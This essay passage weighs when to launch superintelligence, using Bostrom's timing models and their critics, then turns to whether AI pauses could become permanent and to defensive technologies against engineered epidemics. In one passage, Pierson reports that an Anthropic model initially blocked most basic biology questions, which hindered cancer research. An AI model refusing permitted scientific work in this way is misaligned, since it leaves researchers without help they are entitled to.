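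He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years. He then supposes that a successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Young adults in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. At that rate people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

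(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The same formula gives much lower limits if AI does less for health.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable risk if life is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| 200 | 80% | 90% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 45 | 11.1% | 55.6% |

Bostrom himself includes the 60-year case, in which AI improves medicine but does not affect ageing. A gain of 20 years would be very large by historical standards, yet it lowers the limit from 97% to a third. The 97% figure therefore depends almost entirely on a cure for ageing. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026), he stresses that the 1,400-year estimate is hypothetical and that no clinical evidence supports it.

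A one-in-three risk is still very high, but "now or never" is also an unrealistic choice. A patient who expects surgeons to improve may do better to wait.

### How long to wait

In the timing model, safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. Write p for the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, r for the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ for the yearly chance of dying before launch (1/40) and m₁ for the chance afterwards (1/1,400). Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

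r · p > m₀ · (1 − p) − m₁.

The left side is how much another year of research would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The right side is the chance that a given person dies during that year and so misses a launch that would have succeeded, with a tiny correction for the ordinary year of life gained by those who survive it. The best time to launch is when the two sides are equal.

Suppose the risk starts at 50%. The second column of the table shows how far it should fall before launch.

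| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Waiting mostly means more deaths if research achieves little, and a short wait is enough if it works very quickly. The longest waits make sense when research works at a moderate pace, especially if the initial risk is very high.

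*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then adds three complications. The next table shows their effect when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above.

| Assumptions | Start at 20% risk | Start at 50% risk | Start at 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
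| Life after launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting delays the launch because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life, while death this year still counts almost in full. The effect is much larger when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. The prospect of a better life after launch makes people more impatient. If the improvement is large enough, discounting favors an earlier launch, because people want the better years soon.

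Risk aversion means that each additional year of life adds less value than the one before. Bostrom uses a mild level of risk aversion, a γ of 0.26, which he takes from research in health economics. Someone with this γ and 40 years left to live would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and 80 more years of life. They would accept the coin flip if the prize were about 102 years, or 2.6 times their remaining lifespan, which many people would still refuse.

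The model also overstates how deadly waiting is. At a constant annual death rate of 1/40, 2.5% of the world's 8.2 billion people would die in the first year, or about 560,000 a day. The true figure is the 170,000 a day that Bostrom cites at the start, or about 0.75% of the population a year. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of a decade or two. If the death rate averages 1% over that period as today's population ages, the best wait in the 50% example rises from about nine years to 17, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 8%.

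### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

In the model so far, a year of safety research reduces the risk by the same proportion whenever it happens. Bostrom expects research to go much faster once a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could then run the system under restrictions, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research, instead of having to guess how it will work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns as researchers run out of easier problems.

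Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready. Researchers then reduce it at a rate of 90% a year for three months, to 11%, and at 50% a year for the next twelve months, to 5.6%. After that, the rate drops to 10% a year. Under the rule above, waiting at that rate is worthwhile only while the risk is above 19%, so the pause should end. The 15-month pause has removed nearly three quarters of the risk. The same 15 months of research before the system existed, at 10% a year, would have reduced the risk only to 17.5%.

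This is why, in many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to speed up development and then use some of the time saved for a pause of months or a few years, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on the developer actually stopping at the right moment, when the commercial value of launching would be greatest. It also depends on safety research advancing rapidly once the finished system is available to work with, which nobody has yet been able to measure. If working with that system were no more productive than earlier research, there would be no special reason to save the pause for the end.

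Bostrom also considers what to do when people don't know how dangerous the system is. He assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail each safety test. Developers should then base the launch date on the test results, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. The tests only help if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

### How soon death rates could fall

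The models assume that death rates drop as soon as a launch succeeds. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would save many lives quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. A superintelligence might design better treatments and trials, but it would still have to find out how those treatments affect people over time, and proving that a drug prevents deaths in old age could take years.

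Ordinary drug development takes about ten years from the first human trial to approval, and roughly nine in ten candidates fail. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 molecules discovered with AI had passed the first stage of trials, which mainly tests safety, a rate well above the industry average. But only four of ten had passed the second stage, which begins to test whether a drug works, and that is about average. Ten is a small sample, and AI has improved a great deal since then, but the result suggests that designing a safe molecule is easier to speed up than understanding a disease.

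The next table adds a delay between a successful launch and the arrival of rejuvenation treatments for everyone. People die at the old rate until the treatments arrive. The table keeps Bostrom's other assumptions for the choice between launching now and never launching.

| Gap | People who die before treatment arrives | Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable risk with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
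| None | 0% | 97% | 44% |
| 10 years | 22% | 96% | 31% |
| 20 years | 39% | 95% | 21% |
| 40 years | 63% | 93% | 8% |

Without discounting, the gap hardly matters, because even a modest chance of 1,400 years outweighs 40 ordinary years. At a 3% discount rate, however, a 20-year gap halves the acceptable risk.

If trials are what holds cures back, a year's delay in AI would delay cures by less than a year, since doctors would still be testing ideas they already had. Emma Pierson, an AI professor, makes a similar point in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, 2026). She notes that AI has advanced fastest in fields such as chess, mathematics and coding, where a system can experiment freely and see the results at once. Cancer researchers have limited data and can't experiment freely on patients. They also haven't yet made full use of existing tools, such as the protein-structure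 predictor AlphaFold.

Pierson has more reason than most people to want a quick cure for cancer. She carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of the disease, surgeons recently removed her ovaries, and by 40 her chance of breast cancer will be one in four. Dario Amodei, who mentored her when she entered the field and now heads the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95%. Pierson says she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were all it did. But she hopes for delays, because she doubts that a cure will come soon and thinks institutions aren't ready for the other changes AI will bring. She also gives an example of how safety measures can hinder medical research. Anthropic feared that people would use its Fable 5 model to make biological weapons, so it initially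 blocked most basic biology questions, which made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker models.

A cure for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would weaken the case for haste even more. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine will soon slow age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then lose as many lives as waiting less than ten years would today. Someone who wants to save existing people could therefore work on both longevity research and slowing AI.

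### The people the calculation leaves out

Bostrom sets aside future generations and says that including them would require a separate analysis. Excluding them affects the answer more than any of the complications he considers. The table again uses a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Whose lives count | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 9 years | 19% |
| People alive now, plus all future generations at the same total weight | 17 years | 8% |
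| Everyone equally, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 38 years | 0.9% |
| Everyone equally, with no other dangers and a billion-year future | 169 years | About one in 100 million |

Safety research would probably slow down long before the end of a 169-year wait, so the last row is only an illustration. In the more informative second row, someone who cares no more about humanity's whole future than about the people alive today should wait nearly twice as long as Bostrom's model implies.

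Even the impersonal view doesn't require waiting until the risk is zero, because other dangers continue in the meantime. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk, so a selfish developer may launch before it is in humanity's interest. Safety techniques can make the gamble more attractive to such a developer, so they won't always reduce the overall danger.

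Bostrom has told critics that, all things considered, he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view. He thinks it may be part of a better view, and points out that his earlier papers focused just as narrowly on the impersonal side. He also argues that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing every possible future person equally. That is true, but few people are indifferent to whether humanity continues, and even moderate concern for it changes the result.

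### Gambling with other people's lives

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking about AI, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper omits the question of consent. Unlike a heart patient deciding whether to have surgery, most people would have no say in the launch of a superintelligence that might kill them. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a developer should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

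People's interests also conflict. With the same 50% risk, falling by 10% a year, Bostrom's model implies that someone who expects to live five more years should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom recognizes this conflict, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that badly off people want others to take the gamble for them, and Pierson, who is at high risk of cancer, does not want that.

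Averages can also hide what people are being asked to accept. Killing 97% of humanity for certain, so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Nearly everyone would call that monstrous. Like Jones's models, the go/no-go calculation treats it as equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom says he didn't intend that calculation to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and his later models include caution and delay. But even in those models, the best time to launch can come while the risk is still large. In the basic timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%.

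Most people also care about things other than their own lifespan. Bostrom acknowledges that grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but replies that young people also want their parents and grandparents to live, so the two effects roughly cancel. But people may also want their children to have children, or want to live in a world they can understand. Häggström suspects that if you asked the average person what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000, they would say well below 1%, or think you were crazy for asking. Nobody can calculate what risk people would accept, though surveys could help answer the question.

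Some people who like technology also doubt that longer lives would outweigh everything else. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, who describes nuclear power as "glorious", argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (2026) that people fear losing their agency and purpose, and that a cure for cancer won't fix that. Death is also the worst outcome in the models. If an AI launch could end in permanent tyranny, the acceptable risk would be lower.

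### The pauses Bostrom would support

Bostrom insists that the paper doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Häggström sees this as avoiding responsibility, and fears that AI executives will treat the calculations as permission to race ahead. They could quote the paper's memorable phrases for that purpose, but to follow its argument they would also have to stop before launch.

He is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. He is warier of government bans, which could last much longer than intended or push development into military programmes or other countries. He still sees a possible role for a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that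 their biggest data centres are idle.

He took a similar position in a later interview on The Joe Rogan Experience. According to Shortform's summary of the episode, *#2525*, he said that a brief, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could vastly improve safety, but doubted that voluntary slowdowns were feasible under commercial pressure and competition with China.

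## Whether a slowdown could become permanent

Bostrom worries that a government ban on AI could outlast its purpose. Many progress advocates fear, more broadly, that a society that deliberately slows technology down may never speed it up again.

### What counts as permanent

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses "permanent stagnation" for futures in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the highest levels of productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. Civilization might collapse for good, or collapse and recover repeatedly. It might also reach a plateau, where people keep what they have but invent little more, and the argument about slowing down is mostly about this possibility.

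Slow growth is much less serious than a plateau if the future is long. An economy growing at 2% a year becomes 100 times larger in about 230 years, and one growing at 0.1% still does so in about 4,600 years.

Bostrom considers permanent stagnation comparable to extinction because either would prevent humanity from achieving nearly all of its potential. Progress advocates can reach a similar conclusion from nearer-term effects. Poor countries could keep catching up for decades using existing technology, but diseases that are incurable now would remain so, and living standards would eventually stop rising everywhere.

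The two groups may still mean different things by "permanent". A 60-year halt would be permanent for most people alive today, because it would outlast them. Someone who expects humanity to have a billion good years ahead would worry less about the time lost in even a 1,000-year halt than about the dangers humanity would face during it.

### Running out of ideas or people

Progress could stop without anyone deciding to stop it. Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked for signs of this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), defining research productivity as the growth rate divided by research effort. They found that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold, so growth had slowed by a little under half. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate, but each doubling in transistors per chip took more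 than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. The country would have to double its research effort that often just to keep growth steady. If 1% of workers do research today, every worker would have to do it in 86 years.

A shrinking population makes the problem worse. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones shows that living standards can then approach a fixed ceiling while the number of people falls towards zero, an outcome he calls the "Empty Planet". In a simple version of the model, N people do research, A is the stock of ideas, and income per person is proportional to A. The growth rate is

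k · N / A^φ,

where k is a constant and φ (phi) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If growth starts at g and the population shrinks at a rate n, income can never exceed

(1 + φg/n)^(1/φ)

times its present level. Bloom and his colleagues put φ at about 3 for the American economy. The table uses that figure and starts from 2% growth.

| Population | Growth after a century | Income after a century | Ceiling on income |
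|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.29% | 1.9 times today's | None |
| Shrinks 0.5% a year | 0.21% | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 0.15% | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| Shrinks 2% a year | 0.08% | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |

Women in rich countries have about 1.5 children on average, which without immigration would eventually shrink the population by roughly 1% a year. In the model, growth slows sharply even with a constant population, because past growth relied on an ever larger research workforce. But the model's projections for the coming decades are pessimistic because they exclude any rise in the share of people doing research. China and India could still train many more scientists. Birth rates could also recover over the centuries it would take for the population to die out.

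### MacAskill's estimate

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, used both arguments in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He noted that Einstein revolutionized physics in 1905 while working as a patent clerk, whereas the Large Hadron Collider cost about $5 billion and needed thousands of people. He put the chance of stagnation this century at 35%, higher than for any other path he considered. He argued that even if stagnation had a 90% chance of lasting only a couple of centuries, a 10% chance of it lasting 10,000 years would bring the expected length to over 1,000 years. He worried mainly that humanity would spend that time exposed to weapons it had already invented.

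*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critique on the blog Crooked Timber, says William MacAskill's argument rests on the idea that stagnation is inevitable. That overstates his estimate of 35%, but others thought even 35% was far too high. *My take on What We Owe the Future*, a review published soon after the book, puts the chance of stagnation at 5%, as did a group of five forecasters that included the reviewer. The review puts the expected length of stagnation at 600 years.

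Much of the gap comes from different forecasts about AI. MacAskill gave transformative AI about a 33% chance this century and the reviewer gave it 80%. MacAskill's figures imply about a 52% chance of stagnation if such AI doesn't arrive, and the reviewer's imply 25%. The review also argues that economic statistics miss much of the value of the internet, so research productivity may have fallen less than it appears. And if growth did stall, some country would probably try human cloning or genetic enhancement to restart it.

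MacAskill later told 80,000 Hours that he had changed his view on AI timelines and took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. Someone who kept his 52% but gave transformative AI a 90% chance would put stagnation at about 5%, close to the reviewer's figure. On these numbers, progress is very unlikely to stall this century unless advanced AI fails to arrive, which could happen because people decide not to build it.

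### Nuclear power

Progress advocates often cite nuclear power as a technology that fear and regulation stopped. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the early 1970s, but completed none of those they ordered between 1975 and the end of the century.

In a 2021 review of Jack Devanney's book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, Crawford blames the failure on a rule that radiation must be "as low as reasonably achievable". If reactors become cheaper than coal plants, regulators can keep calling further precautions reasonable until the savings are gone. A rule like this can outlive its purpose because it sets no level at which reactors are safe enough.

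But nuclear power had other problems at the same time. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had planned, and high interest rates made expensive plants harder to finance. Reactor orders had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that most of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules caused some of that extra work, but so did poor management and designs that changed during construction. South Korea also regulated its reactors, yet Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that its construction costs had fallen by about half since the 1970s, partly because it built the same designs repeatedly.

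So regulation was probably one important cause among several. Nuclear power shows how long a useful technology can stall in a rich country and how hard it is to restart. The two reactors that Georgia finished in 2023 and 2024 cost more than twice their original budget and came about seven years late, partly because American builders had little recent experience building reactors. But nuclear power is a poor example of permanent stagnation, because China kept building reactors, global nuclear generation reached a record in 2024, and Belgium repealed its 2003 phase-out law in 2025.

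### The long reflection

Some risk researchers have proposed a very long delay. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there. It would then spend as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. He calls this second stage the "long reflection".

Crawford hadn't read the book when he commented on the idea in 2021, but it sounded to him like a reason not to accelerate progress. He supported specific precautions but didn't see how "this technology seems dangerous" justified going slower in general. He thought progress was too obviously valuable, and future risks too hard to predict.

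This partly misses Ord's proposal. The reflection begins only once humanity is safe, and people could go on curing diseases and getting richer while it lasts. The economist Robin Hanson made a more damaging criticism the same year. He argued that preventing irreversible steps for centuries would require an authority able to stop everyone from taking them. That authority would also decide when people had reflected enough, and its leaders might prefer to stay in charge. The reflection could then end in the plateau that Bostrom warned about.

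### Whether AI would start again

The AI version of this argument depends more on money than on world government. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues that only two basic forces drive AI progress. These are Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, and growing investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. Wolajacy argues that a pause would end the boom and investors would be slow to return, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress. In wolajacy's view, people should go ahead while the money is available, because never building superintelligence would be worse than taking a moderate existential risk.

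As evidence that markets panic easily, wolajacy cites the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to have Huang reinstated. But a government that cares this much about AI stocks might also work hard to revive investment after a pause.

Three weeks before wolajacy's essay appeared, the AI researcher Grace (2026) argued the opposite in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks that if people stopped AI development, there would be little risk of it staying stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

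Remembering a technology doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for it or be allowed to use it. Concorde is still remembered, but no airline has flown passengers at supersonic speed since its last flight in 2003. But wolajacy's own premises imply a long delay rather than a permanent halt. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it improves a thousandfold in 25 years, and a project that needs a trillion-dollar boom today would then cost a billion dollars. Chips might improve more slowly without demand from AI companies, especially as each doubling takes more researchers. On the other hand, wolajacy leaves out better algorithms, which also make AI cheaper to train.

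Investment in AI has fallen sharply before. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) describes the "AI winters" that followed booms in the 1970s and 1980s, and says no earlier AI bubble matched the present one. Investment recovered both times. A crash now would be larger, but it would leave behind data centres that researchers could rent cheaply until the chips wore out.

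The boom may also end without a pause. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo notes that the largest training run cost about $5 million in 2020 and that costs rose roughly 300-fold over the next five years. Another such rise would bring the cost to $500 billion in 2030, more than technology companies could afford. If AI hasn't transformed the economy by then, he expects something of an AI winter. This gives wolajacy a reason for urgency, but it also means a pause would cut short a boom that was going to slow anyway.

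A deliberate ban could last longer than a shortage of money. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom said it would be a tragedy if humanity never developed advanced AI, and worried that public fear might go too far. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an EA Forum post, says there is a considerable chance that society would end up with an indefinite ban in practice. Some people want an indefinite ban. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes plans for a global pause that would ideally last decades, with the option to "fortify" it so that it could last indefinitely.

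An indefinite ban would be hard to enforce. As algorithms and chips improved, a developer would need less and less hardware to build a dangerous system, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller computers. Unless the ban also stopped research on algorithms and chips, it would either fail or require something like the surveillance regime that Bostrom and Hanson fear. A permanent ban would therefore need far stronger institutions than a ten-year pause.

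How much the chance of permanence matters depends on the danger that a pause would avert. Suppose a pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from a to b, but has a chance q of lasting forever, and count a permanent plateau as worth nothing. The pause is worthwhile when

(1 − q)(1 − b) > 1 − a.

| Risk without a pause | Risk after a pause | Highest acceptable chance that it lasts forever |
|---|---|---|
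| 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |

Grace thinks the stakes of overregulating AI are minuscule next to the stakes of underregulating it. That follows if the risk from AI is high and a pause would greatly reduce it. Someone who thinks AI is already fairly safe, or that a pause would achieve little, can reasonably oppose one with even a small chance of becoming permanent.

### Pauses that ended and bans that lasted

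Past restraints on research and technology have lasted anywhere from months to decades.

| Restraint | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | February 1975 |
| Researchers' moratorium on making bird flu more transmissible | January 2012 | January 2013 |
| US funding pause on making flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous | October 2014 | December 2017 |
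| US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land | 1973 | Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025 |
| US bar on trials that would use gene-edited embryos | December 2015 | No end date |

Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, is Grace's best example. Biologists stopped some experiments because they didn't know whether altered bacteria might spread disease. At the Asilomar conference seven months later, they replaced the moratorium with a set of precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US government adopted guidelines in 1976 and soon began to relax them as evidence of safety accumulated. By 1982 American patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

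Changing the genes that people pass on to their children has gone differently. Congress keeps renewing a clause in the annual budget that bars regulators from considering trials of such changes. In 2019 a group of prominent scientists proposed a worldwide moratorium, perhaps for five years, on creating children with altered genes. In 2025 three organizations of gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

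Bans on human cloning have also lasted, and *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* uses cloning and embryo editing as its precedents. Better safety data might weaken the case against either technology, but many people object to designing children at all, and no experiment could answer that objection. Few patients need these technologies, since embryo screening already helps most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease. By contrast, the biologists at Asilomar had a specific question they could investigate, and hospitals and companies were eager for the results.

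AI has even more commercial demand behind it than genetic engineering did, which supports Grace's argument. But opposition to AI is about jobs as well as safety, because AI systems often replace workers, and those workers can vote. If a pause began because of the danger of losing control of AI, and voters came to value it for protecting their jobs, it might continue even after the control problem was solved.

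Setting conditions for restarting could help keep a slowdown from becoming permanent. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause by a single company that ends if other developers don't join it. The company moves staff to safety research and products instead of firing them, so it keeps its skills and income. But a written condition does not guarantee that work will restart on time. The bird flu researchers promised a 60-day pause, which lasted a year.

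### When machines do research

Bloom and Jones made their measurements when only people did research, but AI now does it too. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

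Fields that rely on slow physical tests, such as medicine, will benefit more slowly from AI, and ideas are still getting harder to find. wolajacy complains that AI progress no longer looks exponential after accounting for investment. Bloom and his colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere, where steady gains required more and more investment. But the supply of researchers no longer depends on how many children people have. In Jones's model, if AI systems supplied as much research as people do today and that amount never shrank, income would grow without limit, even as the human population declined. It would rise slowly, to about twice today's level in a century and four times in a thousand years. If the number of AI researchers kept growing, progress could be much faster.

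This makes a total and permanent ban on AI look worse than it did in 2022, because society would be giving up its best remedy for scarcer ideas and smaller populations. But a pause in training more powerful systems would let scientists keep using the models they already have, so even if it lasted far too long, they would have more help than any earlier generation had.

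## Changing the order of technologies instead of the speed

A pause on AI would delay one technology while others advanced, so it would change the order in which inventions arrive as well as their pace. *Differential development* means changing that order on purpose, by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

In 2002, Bostrom proposed changing the order of technologies because he doubted that bans would hold. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may work well enough even if some people break it, but a single breach of a ban on self-copying nanomachines could be fatal. Even if people can't prevent a dangerous technology forever, they may be able to delay it until a defence is ready. In biology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

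Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for research policy. They recommend delaying technologies that increase risk and favouring three kinds that reduce it. One of the co-authors gives examples in a chapter, Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*:

- *Safety technologies* modify the risky technology itself. Biologists could give engineered organisms a different genetic code, so that they can't exchange genes with wild ones.
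- *Defensive technologies* leave the risky technology alone but reduce the harm it does. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses would be one.
- *Substitutes* provide the same benefit more safely. Solar power can replace coal, for instance.

The principle is useful only if people can tell in advance which technologies are dangerous and can change when they arrive. Solar power shows that people can change the timing. Its supporters kept paying for panels that were far too expensive to compete, and the price fell by about 20% with every doubling of total shipments. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by almost 90%.

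Sandberg also reviewed past bans and found that none was fully effective. They worked best when a technology needed large, visible facilities, few people wanted it and one authority could decide. Software for designing viruses probably meets none of these conditions, so it is a good candidate for developing defences early.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a name that technologists liked, "d/acc". The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration (Buterin, *d/acc*, 2025). He wants people to build technologies that make defence easier than attack, without handing more power to a central authority.

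This differs from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose supporters want technology in general to advance as fast as possible. Buterin thinks that if attack becomes easier than defence, people will face constant danger until someone offers to protect them and then stays in charge for good. He also rejects general restraint, because delay does harm and whoever cheats gets ahead. He opposes centralized safety measures too, since the authority in charge may cause the danger. He points out that governments funded the virus research that may have started the COVID-19 pandemic.

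According to 80,000 Hours, Buterin's first essay on the subject inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to create a programme for companies that build defensive technology.

### An engineered epidemic

If AI makes it much easier to design a contagious virus, three defences could work together. Far-UVC lamps give off ultraviolet light that kills germs but barely penetrates skin, so they can stay on in occupied rooms. Metagenomic monitoring reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so it can find a virus nobody was looking for. Vaccine platforms are reusable designs into which manufacturers insert a new virus's genetic sequence.

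Suppose each infected person infects three others five days later, and monitoring raises the alarm when there are 1,000 new infections every five days. The table shows how many new infections there will be every five days when a vaccine is ready, if lamps, filters and masks have cut transmission in the meantime.

| Cut in transmission | People each case infects | New infections per five days, if the vaccine takes 100 days | If it takes 200 days |
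|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Billions already infected | Billions already infected |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.3 million | Billions already infected |
| 60% | 1.2 | 38,000 | 1.5 million |
| 70% | 0.9 | 120 | 15 |

Without cleaner air, even a very fast vaccine comes too late. Cleaner air also makes early detection more useful by slowing the spread. Finding the virus at 10 infections instead of 1,000 gains three weeks if each case infects three people, but four months if each infects 1.2.

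So the lamps should be in place before the design tools spread. That will be hard, because software can spread in a day, while electricians have to install lamps one building at a time. In *Preparing for Launch* (IFP, 2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP) supports far-UVC and flexible vaccine platforms but expects their deployment to be slow compared with the worst pandemics. It therefore also wants companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen their customers and the sequences they order. Screening should probably come first, because there are far fewer of these companies than buildings.

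No single buyer would pay for all of this. Employers, schools and hospitals might buy lamps to reduce ordinary sickness, but they would ignore most of the benefit to everyone else. Monitoring has even less commercial appeal, so governments or philanthropists would have to fund it. Governments can promise to buy vaccine doses before anyone knows whether the vaccines will work, as the United States did during COVID-19.

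It would be hard to know whether the defences had worked, since success means that nothing happens. People would have to test each one separately:

- **Lamps:** Ewan Eadie and colleagues found in 2022 that five far-UVC lamps cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98%. But people catch diseases in many rooms. When Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues tested germicidal ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes, infections fell by only about 9%, which could have been chance. A better trial would cover most of the places where a group of people meet.
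- **Screening:** Testers can place disguised orders and count how many get through. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported that screening software had missed many dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. After an update, it caught 97% of those most likely to work.
- **Monitoring and vaccines:** Officials could secretly add harmless genetic material to sewage and time the alarm, then time how long manufacturers take to produce a trial vaccine.

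### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) tries to put differential development into practice. The original collection had 16 proposals, nine for speeding up science and seven for security. The security proposals include metagenomic monitoring, protecting AI models from theft by foreign governments, and using AI to rewrite widely used software to remove a common type of vulnerability.

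IFP's *Request for Proposals* (2026) reported that by January the software proposal's author had won grants to explore starting a nonprofit, and the monitoring proposal's author was expanding sequencing at the Nucleic Acid Observatory. The largest result was a new billion-dollar National Science Foundation programme, inspired by a proposal for new kinds of research institutions. The programme is a success for progress advocates, but it isn't clearly differential, because better institutions could speed up risky as well as protective research.

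Money for defence is growing too. IFP reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. IFP had estimated that the world spent roughly $100 million a year on technical research into AI misuse and misalignment, so even a tenth of the foundation's money would be 25 times that annual amount. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes an industry fund that gave 11 groups a total of just over $5 million. One funded project, at the California Institute of Technology, uses AI to detect proteins designed to imitate known biological threats.

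People have also applied the idea to AI companies' resources. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) summarizes proposals for the United States to direct computing power and talent towards new uses of AI, safety research and resilience as AI does more of the work of improving AI.

These results are mostly new funding and new organizations. They show that differential development can attract support, but they don't yet show that it makes anyone safer.

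### Why both sides like it

People can support far-UVC without agreeing on how much the distant future matters or how likely extinction is. Collier and Crawford both support it, though for different reasons.

Differential development also needs less cooperation than a ban. If ten funders independently consider a good defensive project and each has only a 20% chance of seeing its value, the chance that at least one pays for it is 89%. If ten laboratories consider a dangerous experiment and each has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 40%. Sandberg calls the second problem the "unilateralist curse" and notes that the same effect is helpful when the project is good.

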